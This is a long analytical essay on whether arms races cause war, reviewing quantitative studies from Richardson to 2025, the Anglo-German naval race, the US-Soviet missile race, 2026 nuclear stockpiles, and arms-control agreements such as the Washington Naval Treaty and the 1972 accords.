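Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He suspected that they had missed some, because historians rarely study budgets closely. The count suggests that most wars begin without an arms race, but because it includes only wars, it cannot show how often a race ends in war. Ten wars would be a high rate if there were 12 arms races in those years, and a low one if there were 200.

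Richardson thought the danger of an arms race lay in its acceleration (how much the yearly growth in arms increases) rather than its speed (how much arms grow each year). In the European budgets he studied, the yearly rise grew every year up to 1913. If the same rises had come in the opposite order, spending would have reached the same level and average growth would have been the same, but the race would have been slowing down. Most later researchers have measured speed, so Richardson's idea remains largely untested.

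### Wallace's cross-table

The first researcher to set off a serious dispute on the question was Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, who included the peaceful cases that Richardson's count lacked. He took 99 serious disputes between major powers and fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending. He then multiplied the two sides' growth rates before the dispute, and counted a high product as an arms race:

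| | Arms race before the dispute | No arms race |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | 23 | 3 |
| **No war** | 5 | 68 |

Of the disputes that came after an arms race, 82% were followed by war, compared with 4% of the others. Wallace concluded that an arms race was at least an early warning of war, and perhaps a large part of the cause.

Critics soon found problems with Wallace's work. If one side's spending grows by 30% a year and the other's by 3%, the product is the same as if both grew by about 9.5%, so the index could score a one-sided build-up as a race. Wallace had also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so one war between three powers on one side and two on the other could count six times as evidence for the theory. One of his pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. He never published his index, and other researchers could not reproduce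 it.

In a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) recoded the disputes for 1816–1970, counting an arms race only when both sides built up their arms. By this measure, only a quarter of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no race before them. In one version of the count, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed a race led to war, compared with 9 of the 73 that did not. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten.

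Diehl's 13 arms races are too few to establish that arms races and war are unrelated, though the result is often read that way. If an arms race raised the chance of war from 8% to 26%, a test on a sample of this size would still fail to detect the effect about half the time.

### Sample's larger counts

A larger set of disputes gave a clearer answer. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) applied the measures of an arms race used by Diehl and another critic to several lists of disputes, and found a positive and significant link between races and war every time. With Diehl's measure and 257 disputes between major states, 26% of the disputes that followed a race became wars, compared with 8% of the rest. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

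Sample also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had both counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. This strengthens the evidence for a link between arms races and war only if disputes without an arms race were less often followed by war within five years.

Such a link might reflect something else the rivals had in common. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, therefore controlled for what each dispute was about, the pair's earlier disputes, the burden of their defence spending and the balance of power between them. Mutual build-ups were still strongly linked to war. Sample attributes this to a culture in which leaders learn to meet threats with shows of strength, so each side's arms change how the other interprets a dispute.

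### The disputes that never happened

All these researchers studied disputes that had already started, but if arms deter, they should prevent some disputes. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. Ten of the racing pairs get into a dispute, and three of those go to war. Forty of the other pairs get into a dispute, and four go to war. A researcher who counts only disputes will find that 30% led to war after a race, compared with 10% without one, although the racing pairs went to war slightly less often overall. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the sample contains only cases in which deterrence has already failed.

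Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying races without looking at whether a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states whose leaders regard each other as enemies, from 1816 to 1993. Races made both disputes and wars more likely, even when they modelled the start of a dispute and its escalation as separate steps. They found no sign that races deter conflict.

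A later data set, *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, adapts their definition. Both rivals must increase military spending or troop numbers by at least 8% a year for at least three years, and historical evidence must suggest that they were arming against each other. Its unit is again the confrontation, so it cannot reveal deterrence, but it covers far more cases than the earlier counts:

| | Cases | Became wars after a race | Became wars without one |
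|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 disputes between major powers | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 disputes between major powers | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 disputes between major powers | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* | 2,324 confrontations between rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In every count except Wallace's, roughly a quarter of disputes that follow an arms race become wars, and in the last two counts the risk is about three times what it is without a race. Most races do not lead to war even when a dispute occurs, and most wars begin without a race. If arms races caused the whole difference in the last row, they would account for about 12 of the 200 wars. On the same assumption, they would account for nearly a third of the wars in Sample's count of major powers. Arms races therefore matter more as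 a possible cause of great-power wars than of wars in general.

### Arming because war is coming

Governments arm when they expect a war, so a build-up can come before a war without having caused it. It is also sometimes hard to distinguish an arms race from mobilisation. Gibler and colleagues' list included a race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944, when the two were already at war, and the later data set removes it. The later data set also drops Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s, because Somalia appears to have built up for only one year.

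The largest recent study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), examines military spending instead of arms races. It used data on 161 countries over 75 years to compare each country with itself, controlling for worldwide trends and for conflict in the previous year. It found no rise in conflict in the first few years after an increase in spending. A 12% increase was associated with about a 2% lower chance of conflict ten years later.

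Benmelech and Monteiro argue that because governments spend more when they expect to fight, their method overstates the danger of military spending, and the true effect is at most what they found. The method could also understate the danger. A country that has just entered a war spends heavily and may well be at peace a decade later, which could make the spending look like the cause of the peace.

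Their result also provides little evidence about arms races, because the fall came entirely from civil conflicts, in which a government fights rebels who have no comparable military budget. Conflict between states did not change detectably.

They then studied pairs of countries, adding the two budgets together. Greater joint spending had no significant effect on direct conflict between the two. When they included indirect conflict, such as support for the other's enemies, an 11% increase in joint spending went with a 5.4% lower risk of conflict ten years later. The average risk in any year was only about 2%, so a reduction of that size would lower it to about 1.9%.

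Two countries' combined spending can rise sharply even if only one of them is arming. If one country spends $900 billion and the other $100 billion, a 12% increase by the larger alone raises the total by 11%. The main estimates also leave out pairs that never came into conflict between 1948 and 2023, to avoid including those such as Chile and Nigeria that had no reason to fight. But this removes any pair whose weapons kept the peace throughout. The evidence that arming reduces war between states is therefore weak, though it counts against the idea that any large increase in spending soon brings war.

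Errors in the spending figures affect all this work. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement error threaten existing findings, and they have built a data set that uses many sources to estimate the missing values. Random errors would usually make a real link harder to detect, so they may explain some of the weak results better than the strong ones.

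### Does rivalry cause both?

Two states with a bitter quarrel are likely both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) argued in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample, that researchers needed to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The link is direct if the weapons themselves make leaders more willing to fight, indirect if they lead to war through something else, such as a harder line in negotiations, and spurious if the quarrel causes both the arming and the war.

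In 2011 Rider, Findley and Diehl studied arms races within rivalries to ask whether they cause wars or are only a symptom of rivalry. According to a review by Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, research of this kind has found that arms races play a secondary but still important role in bringing about war within a rivalry. Sample, by contrast, found signs that build-ups before 1946 made escalation more likely whether or not the two states were rivals.

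The answer depends partly on how rivalry is defined. One definition is based on how often two states get into disputes, so it cannot explain why disputes occur. The other is based on historians' judgement of whether leaders saw the other state as an enemy, which is harder for other researchers to replicate. Rivalry also cannot explain why states arm in one decade and not in another, because it can last through both. Greece and the Ottoman Empire, later Turkey, were strategic rivals from 1827 to 1930, while build-ups came and went.

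The naval race between Greece and the Ottoman Empire also shows how an arms race can create a reason to attack. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government set out to acquire two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos and his military adviser Ioannis Metaxas began to consider a preventive war, fought to avoid a later war on worse terms. The First World War broke out before Greece attacked, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet.

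Nioutsikos and colleagues point out that figures would capture the arms orders but miss the plan for war. A cross-table would therefore record a race without a war, which counts against the theory even though this race nearly led to war. Greece's motive for war did not depend on misjudging Ottoman intentions, because the delivery dates alone gave it reason to fear a period of weakness. The one-unit gap in Fearon's model creates the same problem, since a state that falls behind early in a build-up is in the most danger.

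### What changed after 1945

*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) extended the work to all militarised disputes, including those of smaller states. Build-ups raised the chance of war between two major states or two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor state. Disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate under almost all conditions. After the Second World War, build-ups were no longer associated with escalation among major states.

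Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation. A government that expects its cities to survive a war may attack before a rival overtakes it, but one that expects to lose them has little to gain from attacking, whoever is ahead. The statistics cannot isolate this effect, partly because major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that there are few wars to study. Sample also found that the patterns changed substantially in disputes involving minor states, most of which have no nuclear weapons, so something else probably changed too.

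Benmelech and Monteiro's figures suggest a slower shift. They estimated a positive link between spending and conflict in data up to the 1990s, but the estimate had been falling since the 1970s, with no sudden break when the Cold War ended. They offer several explanations, including the growing share of civil wars and the increasing losses trading nations suffer when they fight each other.

### Where the dispute stands

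Most researchers now accept that disputes between rivals who have both been arming are more likely than other disputes to become wars, at least before nuclear weapons, and that Wallace greatly overstated the difference. They still disagree about how much of the difference the weapons cause. Nioutsikos and colleagues call the debate a stalemate because spending figures do not record why governments arm. They propose using the figures to pick out build-ups for historians to examine one by one.

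The disagreement affects what rivals can do to avoid war. If the quarrel causes both the race and the war, cutting arms is not enough, as Richardson warned, and the rivals need to settle the quarrel or come to think better of each other. If the race adds a danger of its own, as it did for Greece, they can reduce that danger while still distrusting each other. For example, they can agree on when new ships or missiles will enter service, so that neither gains a temporary lead that it could use and the other would fear.

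## Two historical races: the Anglo-German navies and the nuclear powers

The arms races between the British and German navies before 1914 and between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945 left unusually full records, including memoranda and forecasts in which governments gave their reasons for arming. In both cases it matters whether each side's planners built in response to the other, whether a pause on one side led to a pause on the other, and what eventually stopped the buildup.

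### Germany's bet on British limits

The German parliament, the Reichstag, passed a navy law in 1898 and a second in 1900 that roughly doubled the planned battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the Imperial Naval Office, designed both. He wanted two large warships for every three British ones (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). A fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and he expected it to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power.

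The Naval Office's budget department set out the reasoning in a draft memorandum of February 1900, which the online archive German History in Documents and Images has published in translation as *The "Risk Fleet"*. Its officials thought Germany could never do much harm to British trade, because Britain had too many ships and bases overseas. But Britain had no army able to protect it if it lost its home fleet, so a German fleet strong enough to threaten the home fleet would deter a British attack. Under the law of 1898 the German battle fleet would be a third as strong as Britain's, and under the new law it would be two-thirds as strong.

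The officials also argued that Britain would not simply build more ships in response, because it had too many old ones to replace. By 1920 the replacements alone would come to nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the first law. They expected Britain to have trouble finding sailors as well. So the Germans were building with Britain in mind but counting on a weak British reaction. In Richardson's terms, they thought Britain's fatigue would hold it back.

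At first Britain hardly reacted. Its two-power standard required a fleet as large as the next two largest combined, and until well after 1906 its planners worried mainly about France and Russia. Between 1897 and 1904 Britain laid down 62 battleships and armoured cruisers, and Germany 21. For most of that time only Germany was racing, though the figures alone might suggest that both countries were. Britain's attention shifted after Japan destroyed much of the Russian fleet in 1904–05 and Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia. By 1908 German battleships were a primary concern in British naval planning.

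### The dreadnought race

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns that made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had been far behind in older battleships and now had a chance to compete almost from the start. In 1906 the Reichstag approved building three large ships a year. In 1908 it raised the rate to four a year until 1911, after which the rate would fall to two.

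The History Learning Site gives the number of dreadnoughts that each country added. It counts battle-cruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour, separately:

| | Added by Britain | Added by Germany | British total | German total | German total as a share of British |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
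| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 17 | 59% |

The table dates ships roughly by launch, usually a year or more after the government ordered them, so the low British figures for 1908 and 1909 reflect earlier decisions. Britain laid down four large ships in 1905, three in each of the next two years and only two in 1908. The Liberal government wanted to save money for social programmes and hoped to set an example to other powers.

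Germany raised its own rate from three ships to four in the year when Britain's fell to two. One reason is that the navy laws fixed the number of ships years in advance, and the Reichstag could not reduce it without passing a new law. Another is probably that the British cut looked like the exhaustion that the Naval Office had predicted in 1900, rather than a sign of goodwill.

Britain reacted in 1909, when politicians and newspapers there suspected that Germany was secretly building ships faster than its laws allowed. One report behind the scare concerned a shipyard that had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. The British government planned four new ships, with four more if needed, while campaigners chanted "We want eight and we won't wait". It built all eight, and raising taxes to pay for them led to a constitutional crisis. German leaders, meanwhile, feared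 a surprise British attack on their fleet.

In dreadnoughts alone, Germany met its target of two-thirds of the British number until 1912 and then fell behind. Bönker also counts battle-cruisers and ships still under construction when the war began, which gives Britain 45 ships and Germany 26, or 58%.

The two navies could not both achieve their aims. In 1906 Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted a force near Germany twice as strong as the German fleet. Suppose Germany has ten ships. Britain then wants 20, Germany wants two-thirds of Britain's total, or about 13, and Britain then wants about 27. Each round adds a third to both fleets, so by Richardson's condition the race is a runaway and can end only when one side gives up its ratio.

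### Why the talks failed

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for an agreement. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was willing to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. Britain refused, since it already had superiority and saw no reason to promise neutrality in return for it. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because Tirpitz could block any compromise and the British mainly wanted to keep a clear lead more cheaply.

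Germany passed a new navy law later that year. It added three battleships, but Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons that the main change was that Germany would keep nearly four-fifths of its fleet permanently ready for war. He knew of no modern navy that had done so.

Churchill also proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start new large ships. Baliga and Sjöström, who treat the offer as sincere, write that Germany triggered an arms race by taking a hawkish stance. But by then the race was several years old and Britain was winning it. Baliga and Sjöström's quoted evidence for British sincerity comes from Churchill's own later account, which is not a neutral source, and Bönker dismisses such proposals after 1912 as propaganda. Even if the offer was sincere, Tirpitz could still have had good reason to refuse it, because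 a holiday would have preserved the British lead that Germany was building to reduce.

### Mutual fear or a challenge to the existing order?

Many writers have blamed the race on mutual distrust, and Baliga and Sjöström cite two of them, Sontag and Wainstein. The German fear of a surprise attack and the British alarm of 1909 both fit that explanation. So does the claim in the memorandum of 1900 that a strong fleet would "ensure the peace".

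The case for the other reading is stronger. Tirpitz meant his fleet to win political concessions as well as deter an attack, so Germany would not have been content with security at its existing rank. Eyre Crowe, a senior official in the British Foreign Office, argued in January 1907 that Germany's intentions hardly mattered, because German dominance of Europe would endanger Britain whether or not Germany had planned it. Assurances of peaceful intent could not satisfy officials who reasoned this way.

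Domestic pressure also favoured larger fleets. Bönker describes shipbuilders, newspapers and navy leagues that made a large fleet a test of national greatness in both countries, and politicians who worried that cuts would hurt industry. Historians still disagree about how much the rivalry mattered. Those who study German policy tend to treat the challenge to Britain as serious, while many historians of the Royal Navy now think Germany was less central to British planning than older accounts suggest.

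Britain and Germany were partly in a strategic trap, because both would have saved money if they had frozen their fleets at the ratio they reached anyway. But they disagreed about what the ratio should be, and better information about each other's motives would not have removed that conflict of interest.

Germany scaled back its naval competition because money was limited and the army had a competing claim on it. The government struggled to raise taxes for the ships, and critics inside and outside the government argued that Britain was richer and that Germany needed soldiers more than ships. Russia's military expansion strengthened their case. The sharp rise in German military spending in 1913, which fits badly with Richardson's smooth equations, went mostly to the army. Germany launched only one dreadnought in 1914, and its planners were turning towards submarines, although Bönker notes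 that navy leaders struggled to admit that they had lost.

By 1912 Germany's civilian leaders no longer thought that Britain would tire of the naval race first. The two countries reached no agreement, but the race slowed anyway. They were at war two years later, though Bönker concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision to fight. He does give it an indirect role, arguing that losing the race added to a panic among German leaders that their country was losing its place as a world power, which led them to take greater risks in July 1914.

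### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American officials expected it to deploy intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States could. The expected gap never appeared. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by exaggerating his missile programme.

The episode seemed to show how the whole race worked. According to a view that became common in the 1960s, American planners always overestimated Soviet plans, then built for something even worse. The Soviet Union had to respond to this buildup, and the Americans responded in turn. If this view was right, mistaken beliefs drove the race, and better intelligence would have slowed it.

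The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this view in two articles. The first, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), pointed out that the missile gap had been an error about ICBMs only. In the same years American officials greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

He then tested the claim of constant overestimation. From the annual statements that American Secretaries of Defense presented to Congress between 1962 and 1971, he collected 51 newly declassified forecasts of Soviet forces. Each gave a range, and he compared the range with what the Soviet Union had actually deployed by the date in question:

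| | Forecasts | Middle of the range was too high | Top of the range was too high | Middle of the range as a share of the real number, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

These figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles were already in place or under construction when the forecasters made their predictions. Wohlstetter therefore compared the expected increase with the actual increase. On average, the Soviet Union added three times as many ICBMs as the midpoint of the forecast, and twice as many submarine-launched missiles.

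He blamed the embarrassment of the missile gap, which made officials wary of another false alarm, and a habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Many American strategists believed that a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, so they expected the Soviet Union to stop there. When Soviet construction slowed, perhaps because of winter or because engineers were preparing a better missile, officials and journalists wrongly announced that the programme was levelling off.

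The test is convincing against the claim that Americans always overestimated, but it is weaker than its 51 forecasts make it look. The forecasts overlap, and two Secretaries of Defense made them about a single build-up, so they are closer to one long mistake than to 51 separate ones. They also begin in 1962, after fear of a missile gap had already helped to justify a large American programme. Wohlstetter himself thought officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low, and occasionally got it right.

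His other argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a spiral. A government that expects a larger threat may decide to build less, so its reaction line can slope downwards. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, justified not building a full missile defence of American cities by saying that growing Soviet missile forces could overwhelm it. In the early 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences, partly because planners thought long-range missiles were far off.

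Wohlstetter also ridiculed a 1958 study in which the National Planning Association, an American research group, calculated that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers. The West, it calculated, might then build half a million in return. That many missiles would have cost more than the output of the United States, so the government would have stopped long before building them all.

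### A Soviet build-up after the American one

The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, when it had 1,054, and the Soviet Union kept building:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | Still adding ICBMs | About 200 ICBMs |
| Mid-1967 | 1,054 | About 570 |
| October 1967 | 1,054 | 720 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | About 1,500 |
| Mid-1970s | 1,054, carrying about 2,200 warheads | Adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year |

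The Soviet Union did not pause when the United States did. This is weaker evidence against the action-reaction account if the Soviet Union was reacting to the size of the American force rather than its growth. In the main example of Richardson's equations, if A stays at 3 units and B has only 1, B builds at a rate of 3 − 2 + 3 = 4, even though A has stopped building. Some American officials took this view at the time. Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* reports that supporters of arms control in the administration thought the Soviet Union wanted parity so that it would not have to negotiate from weakness.

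Seeking parity in launchers would explain the Soviet build-up to about 1,054 but not the next 450. Wohlstetter suggested that Soviet leaders may have gone further because they expected the Americans not to respond, which would have made an advantage easy to gain. But Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) notes that the United States still led in total strategic warheads and in its forces' ability to survive an attack. Soviet planners who compared warheads would have had reason to keep building, and American launcher figures do not show which comparison they were making.

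The United States did not really pause either. From 1970 it replaced many of its ICBMs with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could each strike a different target. This doubled the number of warheads on its ICBMs without adding launchers. The Soviet Union deployed its first missile of this kind in 1974.

This frightened American planners, because multiple warheads can make it advantageous to strike first. Some intelligence projections estimated that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. If the Soviet force had started level with the American one and gone on adding 500 warheads a year, it would have had about 7,000. Many Americans came to believe in a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their ICBMs. Podvig concluded that the window never existed, because the United States had seriously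 overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do.

American forecasters predicted too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s, then overestimated the missiles' capability in the 1970s. The second error helped revive fear of the Soviet Union, an effect that Wohlstetter's evidence could not have revealed because it covered only numbers.

### Rivalry, bureaucracy and technology

Some critics thought that the United States was mainly racing itself. Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), quotes Congressman Les Aspin, who said that the real competition was between the Army and the Navy and never with the Soviet Union. The documents offer some support for this view. In 1957 a naval research group argued that the United States should aim its long-range missiles only at Soviet cities, which would take at most 1,000 megatons, compared with at least 10,000 for Soviet weapons. The group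 concluded that ships and soldiers would then matter more, which served the Navy's interests.

Wohlstetter accepted that such interests affected decisions, but he denied that they had to push spending up. Other departments compete for the same money, and bureaucracies often resist new weapons. American spending on strategic forces had fallen almost continuously since 1961. He therefore rejected the word "race", which he thought required at least a rising trend.

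That definition is too narrow for identifying a strategic trap, since rivals can be trapped while their budgets are flat or falling. Wohlstetter's budget figures are good evidence against a runaway race, but they don't show whether the two countries had settled into an armed equilibrium that both disliked.

The strategist Colin Gray took a position between the two. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), he agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, but added that each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programmes. The evidence best fits Gray's view. The two countries watched and responded to each other, though slowly and not always with the same kind of weapon, while technology and internal politics also strongly influenced what they built.

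The total American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then declined, mostly without a treaty requiring it. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost two more decades, to about 40,000, and fell only as Soviet policy changed and the state then collapsed. Treaties limited some kinds of weapon during this period. As in the naval race, a decline on one side did not by itself cause a decline on the other.

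### What planners expected, and what hindsight hides

Case histories can show what planners expected, which a table of ships cannot. Germany's Naval Office thought Britain would be too burdened to respond, and American officials thought the Soviet Union would be satisfied with a few hundred missiles. Both forecasts were wrong, and both affected what the forecasters' own country built. Documents can also show who had the power to refuse. A statistical study would treat the German government as a single actor, even though the chancellor wanted an agreement with Britain and an admiral did not.

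But historians know how each race ended, and that affects what they notice. After 1914, foreign observers, especially Americans, saw the naval race as leading directly to the war. During the Cold War, writers used it as a warning about nuclear weapons. Interest in that warning faded after the Cold War ended, and over the same period many historians of the Royal Navy came to think the naval race had mattered less than people supposed. New archival work explains part of this change, but the concerns of each period probably explain some of it too.

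The missile gap has been just as misleading. It became famous because it was a public scandal, while a decade of underestimates remained in classified statements. A study of American forecasts in 1961 would have found that officials exaggerate, one in 1974 would have found that they underestimate, and Podvig found exaggeration again in 2008. It would be unwise to draw a general rule about fear from any one of these episodes.

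### Three nuclear rivals in 2026

The main nuclear rivalry now has three members. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate the size of each country's military stockpile, meaning the warheads available for use, as of January 2026. ExchangeMonitor's *Russia maintains largest nuclear weapons stockpile, report says* (2026) gives the American and Russian numbers on deployed weapons:

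| | Military stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,400 | About 1,770 |
| United States | About 3,700 | About 1,770 |
| China | About 620 | Perhaps up to 34 |

China's stockpile rose from about 600 warheads a year earlier, and Kristensen and Korda expect it to keep growing over the next decade. China already has more ICBM launchers than Russia or the United States, and the American government believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Most of its warheads are still stored away from its missiles, but it may have deployed a few. Those few, together with the early-warning system China is developing, would make it harder for an enemy to destroy its forces in a first strike.

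The three-nation version of Richardson's equations shows that three rivals can be harder to satisfy than two. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, no numbers could satisfy both as long as China had any warheads. Under President Biden, American officials signalled that they might move some way towards such a goal by deploying some or all of the country's reserve warheads to offset Russian and Chinese developments.

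They had not done so by the end of 2025, under Biden or in Trump's first year back in office. The American stockpile was stable that year, and part of the rise in the Russian estimate came from new information instead of new weapons. So there is little sign yet that a third rival has set off a race in warheads, although a few years is too short a time to judge. Both larger powers are also having trouble building new missiles. The American Sentinel ICBM is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches.

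Forecasts of a rival's buildup have again proved premature. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Pentagon predicted a large increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons five years earlier, and that it has not happened so far. If the United States had built up its own arsenal to match the prediction, it would have been responding to weapons that did not exist.

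Mistakes of this kind may now become more common. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, which ended the official declarations of what each side had deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Russian officials said their country would keep to the treaty's main limits for as long as the United States did. The United States could add warheads to its existing missiles fairly quickly, and Russia could do the same as it brings in new ones. Without the declarations, each would have to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether the other was still keeping to the limits.

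## What arms-control agreements show about ways out

Rivals can leave an arms race, or make it less dangerous, if one of five things changes. Each of them has happened at least once:

| What changes | Does it need new payoffs? | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of reaction (*k*, *l*) | Usually | By 2014 the United States had cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, so each could destroy fewer Russian missiles |
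| Grievances (*g*, *h*) | Usually | Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over river dams in 1979, and in 1991 agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants |
| Payoff from arming alone | Yes | In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions |
| Speed of detection | No | Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos in 1972 |
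| Beliefs | No, if both sides already prefer mutual restraint | In 1991 the same two countries cut short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty |

A government usually reacts to a rival's weapons because of the harm they could do to it, and its grievances are about things it could win or lose, so its reactions and grievances normally change with the payoffs. If fear has exaggerated these reactions and grievances, reassurance may be enough to reduce them. Faster detection shortens the time in which a cheat profits, as in the repeated game. Most agreements combine several of these changes, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

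### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all planned larger battleships, and Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battle-cruisers), built or under construction. Together they came to almost 1.9 million tons. The treaty of February 1922 kept most of this plan. With a few exceptions, it banned new capital ships for ten years and limited later ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also set a ceiling for each of five navies:

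| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%, because it believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times as strong at 60%. American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60%, so Hughes held out for that figure. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Without better bases, an American fleet would have reached Japanese waters much weaker than its tonnage suggested. The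 promise therefore reduced what either side could gain by attacking, whatever each believed about the other's intentions.

The governments needed no inspectors because capital ships took years to build, mostly in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another" (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). Small violations were easier to hide, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their permitted weight, but the Admiralty thought these violations too minor to matter.

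The larger problem was that the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number, and the navies began to build cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on numbers in 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12.

Many Japanese officers resented the London terms, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted them. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Battleships were no harder to detect in 1934 than in 1922, but Japan had occupied Manchuria in the meantime, and its leaders no longer preferred mutual restraint on these terms. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which weighed more than 60,000 tons, and hid it so well that the American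 navy did not learn its true size until years later. Spies could evidently discover that a battleship existed more easily than they could learn its size, so the Admiralty had been somewhat too confident.

### The agreements of 1972

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. An interim agreement froze launchers for long-range land-based and submarine missiles for five years, with limits of 2,358 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The United States accepted a lower limit partly because it led in bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and in missiles with several warheads.

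Limiting defences can also reduce offensive weapons. In the earlier example of governments that want only to deter, each needs 1.5 units of missiles to survive a first strike, and both settle at 3. If each builds a defence that can stop half a unit, each needs 2 units to survive, and both settle at 4. The ABM Treaty kept defences too small to raise missile numbers much in this way.

The interim agreement had a gap like the one for cruisers, because it limited launchers but not warheads. In the same example, if extra warheads let each attacking missile destroy 0.8 of a missile on average instead of half, both sides settle at 7.5 instead of 3, even though neither is more hostile. The agreement therefore stopped growth in launchers while the reaction that drove the competition became stronger.

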